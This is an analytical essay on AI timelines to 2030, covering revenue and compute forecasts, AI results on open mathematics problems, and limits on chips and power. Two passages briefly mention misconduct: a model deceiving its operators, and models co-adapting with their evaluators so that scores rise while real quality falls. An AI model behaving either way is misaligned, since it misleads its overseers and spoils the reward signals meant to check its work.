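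The main dispute is whether this amounts to continual learning. Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, and the games have few enough rules to fit in a short file. A large company has thousands of rules, most of them unwritten. An experienced negotiator may not be able to explain how she knows the other side is bluffing, so it isn't obvious what she would put in the file. But a model that can reread everything that has happened since its first day at work has an advantage no employee has. Nobody has yet shown how far that would make up for fixed weights over several years in a job.

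ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, meant to require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Such a test would also be relevant to the abstraction barrier. Sceptics can fairly say that it will show a gap the earlier tests missed. But ARC-AGI-3 was also meant to show such a gap, and the best score on it rose from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 in less than six months. Since missing abilities can arrive that quickly, sceptics can't justify a late date just by listing them, and also need a reason to think the remaining ones will arrive more slowly.

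### Erdil's case from revenue

Erdil (2025) published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* in the same month as DeepMind's paper. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 20 years, and he gave a 30 per cent chance that it would happen within ten. He objected that people with short timelines extrapolate from a vague sense of how impressive models are, when nobody knows how impressive a model has to be before it can do most jobs. He thought revenue was a more reliable trend to extrapolate.

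Erdil's calculation starts with the wages of people who could work from home, which total about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. The country produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives a global figure of roughly $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer jobs of this kind. He then estimated that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, would reach that much revenue in seven or eight years if its sales kept growing at the same percentage rate.

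Almost everything then depends on whether growth slows. Suppose that revenue has to double seven more times and that the next doubling takes a year:

| What happens to the growth rate | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| **It stays the same** | 7 years |
| **It falls by 30% with each doubling** | 26 years |
| **It halves with each doubling, so revenue rises by the same amount every year** | 127 years |

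Erdil thought a path like the middle one was most plausible. Nvidia's revenue had been rising by a roughly constant amount since early 2023, and if that continued, full automation would be centuries away. He considered that too pessimistic, but he expected growth to slow somewhat because very fast growth usually doesn't last. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections, though a company can miss an ambitious projection and still grow very fast.

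The weak point is the $20 trillion target, which depends on AI selling for about as much as the human work it replaces. Electric light replaced candles, but electricity companies never earned what the same amount of candlelight would have cost. If AI did a lawyer's work for a hundredth of the salary, and competition kept the price down, remote work could disappear while Nvidia's revenue was still far below Erdil's threshold.

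### How much computing power would the work need?

Erdil also expects AI to need at least as much computation at first as the brains it replaces. He thinks people who assume that AI will do a task far more cheaply and quickly than a person as soon as it can do it at all are generalizing from tasks people are bad at. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research that OpenAI's Deep Research tool does. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines, because evolution has had a long time to make human brains good at it.

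A common estimate is that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁴. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹, the equivalent of four million brains. Erdil estimates that the world could close this 2,000-fold gap in 20 years if chips kept getting cheaper at the present rate and annual spending on computing reached $10 trillion.

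A defender of short timelines might answer that computing power is growing faster than that, but Erdil is surely right that investment can't keep growing at its current rate for long enough to close a 2,000-fold gap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power grows about 1.5-fold a year from better hardware and 2.5-fold from investment, or 3.75-fold in total. At that rate, the gap would close in less than six years, by late 2030. But spending on Nvidia's chips, which was about $100 billion in 2024, would have to reach nearly $20 trillion a year, or roughly a sixth of everything the world produces.

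A better answer is that AI doesn't have to replace everyone to count as powerful. DeepMind's bar depends on what a system can do, not how many copies the world can afford. A laboratory that ran a few thousand copies of a system better than 99 in 100 skilled adults would have built Exceptional AGI, even if billions of people kept working as before. Erdil's 20-year estimate is for the end of a process that might begin much earlier.

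### Erdil's view since 2025

Erdil has moved his date closer. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, his median for AI able to do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs was 40 years, which implied 2063. Cotra's was 13 years and Kokotajlo's was 4. Erdil's 2025 estimate implied 2045, and in November 2026 he gave 2040 as his median for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The three questions aren't identical, but the wording can't explain a change of 23 years.

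He also gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI will improve itself so fast that it becomes more competent than any human expert before 2029. In 2025 he had put the chance of a comparable acceleration in AI research at only about 10 per cent over a whole decade. A 20 per cent chance is not negligible, so a prominent defender of long timelines now accepts DeepMind's claim about 2030, though he still thinks a later date is more likely.

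Kokotajlo, who was on the same programme, puts the chance above 50 per cent. He thinks weaknesses such as the need for so much data will largely disappear once AI has taken over AI research, so people wouldn't have to solve them first. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, start from METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. They calculate that if METR is right about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, the acceleration is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, their scenario of a very early superintelligence. Erdil doubts that better AI can keep speeding up research while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed.

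One of his predictions will soon test the argument about missing abilities. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Some Steam games take a person more than a hundred hours to finish, so success would be evidence that AI can handle long tasks as well as unfamiliar ones.

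### Powerful AI in a slow world

A third group would be much less surprised by powerful AI in 2030. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society more than any lack of capability. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor called AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, meaning that people adopt it and adapt to it, not that it is unimportant.

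Electricity shows how long adaptation can take. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the rest of the building as it was. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 8.4, a saving of only 30 per cent. Even instant discovery would leave the eight years of testing. Kapoor and colleagues think most people end the argument here, too soon. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and whether regulators could work differently. They think the obstacles are real but that people can remove some of them.

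Software is the obvious place to look for an early effect of AI, because programmers adopted it quickly and don't have to wait for clinical trials. AI Forecast Ledger cites an October Ars Technica article on a study that found AI coding agents produce more code but not more finished software. People still have to review all the extra code, which cancels out the gain.

The same arithmetic as for medicine shows how a large gain in coding can shrink. Suppose that writing code is a third of the work behind a release. If AI makes that part three times faster and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

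1 / (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 1.29

Even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 50 per cent, and by less if the extra code took longer to review.

But review is a human bottleneck only while firms leave it to people. A system that met DeepMind's bar would, by definition, be better than nearly all skilled adults at reviewing code as well as writing it. If firms let it do the review, the bottleneck would shrink, and new firms could design their work around AI from the start instead of having to reorganise. Kapoor and colleagues would probably reply that firms won't hand over responsibility so easily, and that courts, customers and regulators won't let them. That seems right for hospitals and banks, but it is less convincing for the AI companies themselves, which can change their own research methods without outside approval.

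So this group has little reason to reject either of DeepMind's claims, since neither is about the economy. Even Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI may be a normal technology, with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. The disagreement is mostly about what to do. For Kapoor and colleagues, alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, is only one defence among many. They think society's resilience to harm is the most neglected defence, partly because they expect highly capable models to be widely available whatever one company does. DeepMind's safety plan would still matter if companies adopted AI slowly, because a system that could deceive its operators would be dangerous inside a single laboratory long before most companies had worked out how to use it.

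## Does superhuman skill extend beyond tasks with checkable answers?

AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about what it implies for other work. If the skill carries over to work that nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a research question or advising a government, the best human performance is unlikely to be a ceiling in any field. If it doesn't, AI could be far better than people at some jobs, worse than a good professional at many others, and still short of DeepMind's bar for Exceptional AGI.

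### What training needs from a score

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, so it can only be as good as its scores. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey the ways developers obtain them. In one widely used method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group. An attempt with reward r gets an "advantage" of

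A = (r − m) / s

where m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that two attempts out of eight are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem.

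Human ability doesn't appear in this formula, just as it didn't in self-play for Go. A model can keep improving past the best person as long as the rewards stay accurate. They can stay accurate in mathematics because programs such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Checking a solution is also much easier than finding one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku, and Lean can check a proof that no mathematician would have thought of. Tests can check software in a similar way, though less reliably.

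Many other tasks have no such marker. Yang and colleagues cite creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated interactions with software, where several outcomes may be acceptable and their quality depends on context or much later consequences. Developers then rely on human judges, or on a second model that stands in for them. Both make mistakes, and the mistakes do more damage on harder tasks. Suppose a judge approves 95 per cent of good answers and 10 per cent of bad ones. If half of the model's attempts are good, about 90 per cent of the approved answers are good. If only one attempt in 100 is good, that falls to about 9 per cent, and training mostly reinforces bad answers that the judge approved by mistake.

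This is the evaluation problem: somebody has to recognise better work before training can produce more of it. It gets worse as models improve, because the tasks that still have something to teach them are the ones their judges find hardest. Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors once tasks reach expert difficulty. They arrange the possible responses on a ladder, according to what people still have to supply while the model learns:

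| Level | How the model learns |
|---|---|
| **L0** | People judge individual answers. |
| **L1** | People supply the criteria, and a reusable evaluator applies them to many answers. |
| **L2** | Rewards come from somewhere other than human judgement, such as agreement among the model's own answers or what happens when it acts. |
| **L3** | The system also generates its own tasks and practice environments. |
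| **L4** | The model, its rewards and its tasks all develop together. |

L4 is an idealised end point. The higher levels remove the human bottleneck, but also the independent evidence that the work is good. A model that is rewarded for agreeing with itself can become confidently wrong, and Yang and colleagues warn that models and their evaluators may adapt to each other while performance by any outside standard stagnates or declines. Genewein and colleagues think training on a system's own experience, in simulation and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of human text fairly smoothly. That experience is most useful where actions soon have clear results.

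### Open problems in mathematics

Unlike a benchmark question, an open problem has no known answer, so a model can't solve it by remembering the solution. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI proofs for ten difficult problems. Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten got a passing grade across four AI systems.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. By the company's own count, reported in Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), the model solved 63 per cent of the problems in full and special cases of another 27 per cent. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread, is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Before October nobody had excluded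 zeros from any strip of fixed width beside that line. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, settled the full hypothesis.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined. People had tried very hard to solve these problems, which addresses the objection that many open problems are open only because nobody has.

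Two sets of results count against another objection, that AI might be good only at finding counterexamples. A single exception refutes a general claim, so a fast machine could find one by searching widely without much understanding. But counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was also about a fifth, 78 out of 372.

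When OpenAI announced ten solutions in August, at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October figures do include failures. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and the model made some progress on 9 per cent of them. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per success, which is still much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

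The 9 per cent success rate was on questions that no human had previously answered. No single mathematician has ever solved major problems in so many branches of the subject, let alone in one release. AI is now better than the best humans at proving theorems that other people have stated.

### How a model found the 9/4 method

Matrix multiplication provides an example of one of these new ideas. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the schoolbook way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Because the entries can themselves be matrices, a program can apply his method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks, which reduces the total to about n^2.81, since log₂ 7 is about 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any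 method can approach. It can't be below 2, since the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2026 they had proved that it is at most 2.371177, mostly by refining one family of methods.

OpenAI's model started instead with multiplying polynomials. A polynomial such as 2 + 3z + z² can be written as a list of its coefficients (2, 3, 1), and multiplying it by z moves the list one place to the right. The model found a way to get three results from one multiplication. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, generalised this step and made it simple enough to follow by hand.

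Suppose that we want to multiply one polynomial, A, by ten others, P₁ to P₁₀, and that each of them has three coefficients.

1. Combine neighbours to make nine new polynomials: E₁ = P₁ − zP₂, E₂ = P₂ − zP₃, and so on up to E₉ = P₉ − zP₁₀. Each has four coefficients.
2. Multiply each of the nine by A.
3. Shift the second result one place to the right, the third two places, and so on, then add all nine. Almost everything cancels in pairs, leaving AP₁ − z⁹AP₁₀.
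4. Read off AP₁, which fills positions 0 to 4, well clear of the other term, which starts at position 9. Since AE₁ is AP₁ − zAP₂, this gives AP₂, which gives AP₃, and so on.

Nine multiplications have produced ten products. This saves nothing, because the nine new polynomials have 36 coefficients and the original ten had only 30. But positions 5 to 8 of the sum are empty, and the model's idea was to use such a gap by adding one coefficient of an extra polynomial, Q, multiplied by a symbol ε, to the last place of each E. This doesn't make the E's any longer. In the final sum, the middle coefficients of εAQ fall in the gap, where dividing by ε recovers them. Everywhere else, a standard technique from 1980 can remove the terms containing ε at the end. Nine multiplications now give ten complete products and the middle part of an eleventh.

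With c multiplications in place of nine, the number of results rises by a fraction 2/c, while the polynomials get longer by about 3/c. Pass shows how to repeat the step in many variables at once, which amplifies the gain, and how to turn the result into a recipe for matrices. The recipe achieves any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10 this is 2.367, already better than the old record. For c = 100 it is 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

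The method won't speed up real computers, because it is faster only for impractically large matrices, but it is very good evidence about AI. Its central step is a few lines of algebra that specialists had missed for half a century, so it's hard to attribute the success to brute calculation. The result refutes the idea that AI can't be much better than the best humans at recombining human concepts. It doesn't refute the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones. Polynomials, cancelling sums and the trick with ε were all familiar, and the model combined them in a new way.

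People caught up quickly with OpenAI's matrix multiplication result. The proof, released on 2 October, established the 9/4 bound on the exponent without constructing an algorithm. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) supplied one on 27 October, and Pass published his own three days later. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), three other mathematicians extended the result and showed that this kind of argument can't get below 9/4.

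On 24 November OpenAI's model proved that no other kind of algorithm can have a lower exponent either. The 111-page proof works by contradiction. An algorithm with a lower exponent would make it possible to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether the items in a list are all different, until they were below the minimum size set by a separate theorem. The exponent is therefore 9/4, not 2 as was widely guessed, and OpenAI has formalised it in Lean.

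### A correct proof that nobody can read

In the November paper, the model also proved, on the way to its main result, that circuits testing a list for repeats must grow faster than the list itself. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that this was the first bound of its kind and settled a question open since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed this until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is important.

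The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also in the October release, shows the same split within a single document. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is extremely hard. In messages published in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told her husband that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a redundant way of writing down information so that a few spot checks can reveal errors. She also described the paper as so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help, with irrelevant citations and key claims scattered throughout. Training had rewarded correct proofs, and the model produced one. But no program grades how well a proof is explained, and the model explained this one worse than a competent graduate student would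 have.

Her description of the code is also the best evidence so far against a strict abstraction barrier. She thinks there is a lot to learn from the code. If other researchers find that they need it for their own work, the model will have contributed a concept as well as a proof. Roman Sauer's reaction in Proofs and Prompts points towards such a barrier. He called the model's solutions to two very different problems deeply creative, but he recognised in them a favourite trick of his own, replacing one geometrical object with a more flexible one.

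Some mathematicians deny that any of this is progress in mathematics. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that a theorem joins accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it, and that hundreds of unreadable manuscripts use up the attention this requires. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) had made a related case in April, starting from the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. These arguments don't refute the claim that AI can find proofs, and people absorbed the 9/4 method quickly, which suggests that the manuscripts are not all dead ends. The arguments are much stronger as a description of what AI has yet to master, because mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and what a vague question ought to mean.

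Checkable problems often depend on somebody's judgement that can't be checked. The problems of Paul Erdős, a popular test for AI, are an example. Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each before anyone could say whether it had been solved.

### Breaking a code, and counting bugs

Cryptography provides a test with practical consequences. HAWK was a method for signing digital documents, designed so that even a quantum computer could not forge a signature. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in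 usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack was published, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Halving the strength to 64 bits reduces that to about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. The reviewers were specialists with a professional interest in finding such flaws, so the attack is a fair comparison with skilled people. The task is still checkable, though, because other cryptographers can work through an attack once they have it. The researcher also supplied some of the judgement, telling the model in one prompt that Willison quotes to skip the easy flaws and look for "genuinely hard findings".

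Finding bugs in software is a related skill, and the number of discoveries there is a poor measure of their importance. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that AI gets credit for most of the extra flaws disclosed in 2026 in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software. But disclosures of severe flaws have generally accelerated less than disclosures of minor ones, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly than the number of known flaws. METR has the same difficulty with mathematics, where researchers in some fields are posting twice as many papers as a year ago and nobody has a good measure of the extra papers' value.

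### Work that is harder to mark

METR tried to directly measure how models do on tasks that are hard to score in the November tests, where its staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, though they also found models improving on the tasks that are hard to score. Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests, said he was not surprised by the poor results, and called for much more work of this kind.

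The zero for evaluation design could hide a great deal of improvement, because an expert can't use a design until it reaches a certain standard. It would help to know how often METR's staff would find a design useful if it came from a capable person they didn't know. Still, the result shows that a model able to do days of programming can't yet be relied on to plan research for someone else.

Protein design lies in between, because a laboratory can test whether a designed protein binds to its target, but the test takes far longer than running a program. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described proteins that GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, designed through reasoning and code. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, and the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 per cent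 bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, a summary of a report in *Nature*. At that rate, a laboratory that tested 20 independent designs would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. That makes the skill useful, but showing that it is superhuman would require the best human designers to attempt the same targets with the same tools. A protein that binds is also a long way from a working medicine.

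DeepMind's bar leaves out physical tasks, but controlling a body is a good test of whether skill in language and code transfers to a very different kind of task. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models a simulated humanoid robot and ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a system built to work with text and images, but nowhere near good enough for a factory. A computer can easily check whether a simulated robot has done its task, so a lack of checkable answers can't explain the models' failures. More practice might fix them, and if so, this gap should close sooner than the one in research judgement.

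For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the team required a model to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86 per cent. For comparison, someone who is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, gets five in a row right 86 per cent of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

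Every question on the exam has a checkable answer, so models can still fail at tasks that are easy to do and easy to mark. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling and hide its floor. The "no human ceiling" assumption is about how high AI can go on a task, so a model that proves great theorems supports it even if the model can't read a clock face. When Exceptional AGI arrives depends much more on the floor, because a system must reach the standard on most of a wide range of tasks and employers must be able to trust it with them.

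### A lasting gap or a closing lag?

Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This makes sense, because companies can use almost any amount of computation for reinforcement learning when a program marks the answers, but the computation is much less useful when one doesn't. Naam's comparison of extrapolated time horizons with AI companies' internal work, described earlier, also suggests that the gap is widening. If human judges can't recognise work better than their own, training on their verdicts could level off near the ability of the best judges, which would be a real human ceiling.

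There are three good reasons to expect the lag to close. First, models that practise on proofs and programs may learn habits that are useful elsewhere, such as noticing a mistake and going back. Second, people can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced, as readers do with novels, so human judges can train a model somewhat past human level. Third, the line between tasks with checkable answers and those without moves. Only 42 per cent of the problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof, yet by 10 October Leech and colleagues had counted just three withdrawals and 14 repairs. Few people had read the rest closely by then, so the count must have been incomplete, but it suggests that a model can write mostly sound arguments even where no program has checked them.

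Persuasion is the clearest case of superhuman skill at a task without checkable answers, since AI moved people's opinions further than champion debaters did. But the researchers could still ask participants within minutes how far their opinions had moved, and a developer could train on those responses. Whether a task has a right answer therefore seems to matter less than whether anyone can measure success honestly and fairly quickly. By that standard, a good deal of professional work is within reach, including sales, teaching and much of engineering, but strategy, diplomacy and the choice of research problems are not, or at least not soon.

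A growing chasm is also compatible with there being no ceiling at all. Suppose that the longest checkable task a model can do doubles in length every four months, and that after two years it is eight times as long as the longest open-ended one. Several quite different histories would look the same at that point:

| What happens to open-ended work | Gap after 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
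|---|---|---|---|
| **It started level but doubles only every 8 months** | 8 times | 23 times | 64 times |
| **It stays one year behind** | 8 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| **It speeds up after year 2 and doubles every 3 months** | 8 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| **It stops improving after year 2** | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |

In the first history, the gap between checkable and open-ended work grows forever, but AI still reaches every skill level on open-ended work that it reaches on checkable work, taking twice as long. Only the last history has a ceiling. The evidence from late 2026 is close to a single snapshot, so it can't show which history is correct, though it counts somewhat against the last one because METR found improvement on its hard-to-score tasks.

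To separate them, researchers would have to give successive models the same open-ended tasks, mix in work by top professionals, and have experts judge it all without knowing which is which. METR's evaluation-design task would work if its staff graded every design on a scale instead of only counting the useful ones. The most informative measure would be how often the judges prefer the model's work to the best human's. If that rate keeps rising past 50 per cent, there is no ceiling at the best human. If it stalls around 50 per cent over several generations while scores on checkable tasks keep rising, the sceptics are right about that kind of work. Judges who can't tell excellent work from good work would produce the same stall, so some of the tasks should have outcomes that can be checked later, such as whether a proposed experiment succeeded.

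AI companies could test transfer more directly by taking two copies of a model, giving one much more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and having outsiders compare their legal advice or research plans. A large improvement would mean that progress on checkable tasks also extends to tasks that are hard to check. If there were no improvement, every field without a quick measure of success would need its own way to evaluate answers.

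## Can compute, data, power and money keep growing until 2030?

Training runs can keep growing only if developers can get enough chips, electricity, data and money. DeepMind's safety team took the date 2030 partly from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). In 2024, the largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and that figure was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would multiply it by 4⁶, or about 4,000, giving about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-4's training compute exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text, by a similar factor.

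Epoch AI judged that a run of this size would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It estimated the largest run that each of four bottlenecks would allow:

| Bottleneck | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| **Power** | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| **Chips** | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| **Data** | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| **Latency (delays as chips pass results to one another)** | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

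The study was about what is technically feasible. It left open whether any company would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster of chips costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The largest runs so far

Our World in Data's highest compute estimate to date is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Fourfold growth from the 2024 starting point would have given about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then, so the trend has held almost exactly.

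That is partly luck, because the record moves in jumps. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the record less than doubled in the following 14 months. Epoch AI's database also has no compute estimate for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest.

Companies also choose how much of their compute to put into one run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says they spend heavily on experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to a long and costly run. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Texas data centre, as 吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. Epoch AI estimates that the site had the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, an Nvidia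 chip that analysts use as a unit, early in the year. The world's chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. A company could therefore attempt a much larger run with existing chips if it were willing to make its customers and other researchers wait.

### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100 chips. In 2024, the bottlenecks in chip production were packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of fast memory. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and new chips to be 44 per cent faster each year. At those rates, each year's new chips would provide 1.9 to 2.9 times as much computing power as the previous year's.

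The actual figure is within that range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If the total stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 790 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The 20 million for one enormous run would be 2.5 per cent of that.

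So there should be enough chips for a run of this size, but training compute can't outgrow chip supply forever. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute for everything it did, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. If a company started with an eighth of the world's compute and increased its compute fourfold a year while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold, it would have half of the total after three years. If five companies started with half between them and grew at the same rate, they would be using every AI chip in the world within 18 months.

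Companies also can't keep making up the difference with longer training runs. A company that trains one model for more than a year risks finishing with out-of-date methods. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

The size of the largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects a pause, with none much bigger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 (1.1 million H100-equivalents) until the second half of 2027. Two sites more than three times the size of Colossus 2 should then bring the record back to its trend around the start of 2028.

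Starting from GPT-6 Astra, the possible growth rates lead to very different runs:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Largest run by the end of 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | Date of a 2 × 10²⁹ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4-fold (the long-run trend)** | 4 × 10²⁹ | 19,000 times | Summer 2030 |
| **3.3-fold (the largest data centre)** | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 8,000 times | Early 2031 |
| **2.5-fold (chip supply)** | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2,500 times | Mid-2032 |
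| **1.5-fold (better chips, same spending)** | 5 × 10²⁷ | 270 times | Late 2039 |

If, from tomorrow, training compute grew only as fast as chip supply, the training run that Epoch AI described would come about two years late. A company could shorten the delay by giving one run a larger share of its chips.

### Power

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on growth. Its calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 megawatts to train. The 2030 training run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but chips should be four times as efficient by then, less precise arithmetic should halve the energy, and the run would spread that energy over three times as long. Dividing 5,000 by 4 × 2 × 3 gives about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

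That is more than almost any single site could supply by 2030. The Anthropic–Amazon campus at New Carlisle, the world's largest for part of 2026, had about 1.1 GW. But a company can divide a training run among distant sites, because the sites only need to exchange updates once per batch of data. Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied American company could assemble about 8 GW this way.

In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. Averaged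 over a year, AI's share of the increase is about 44 GW, which would leave room for a 6 GW training run.

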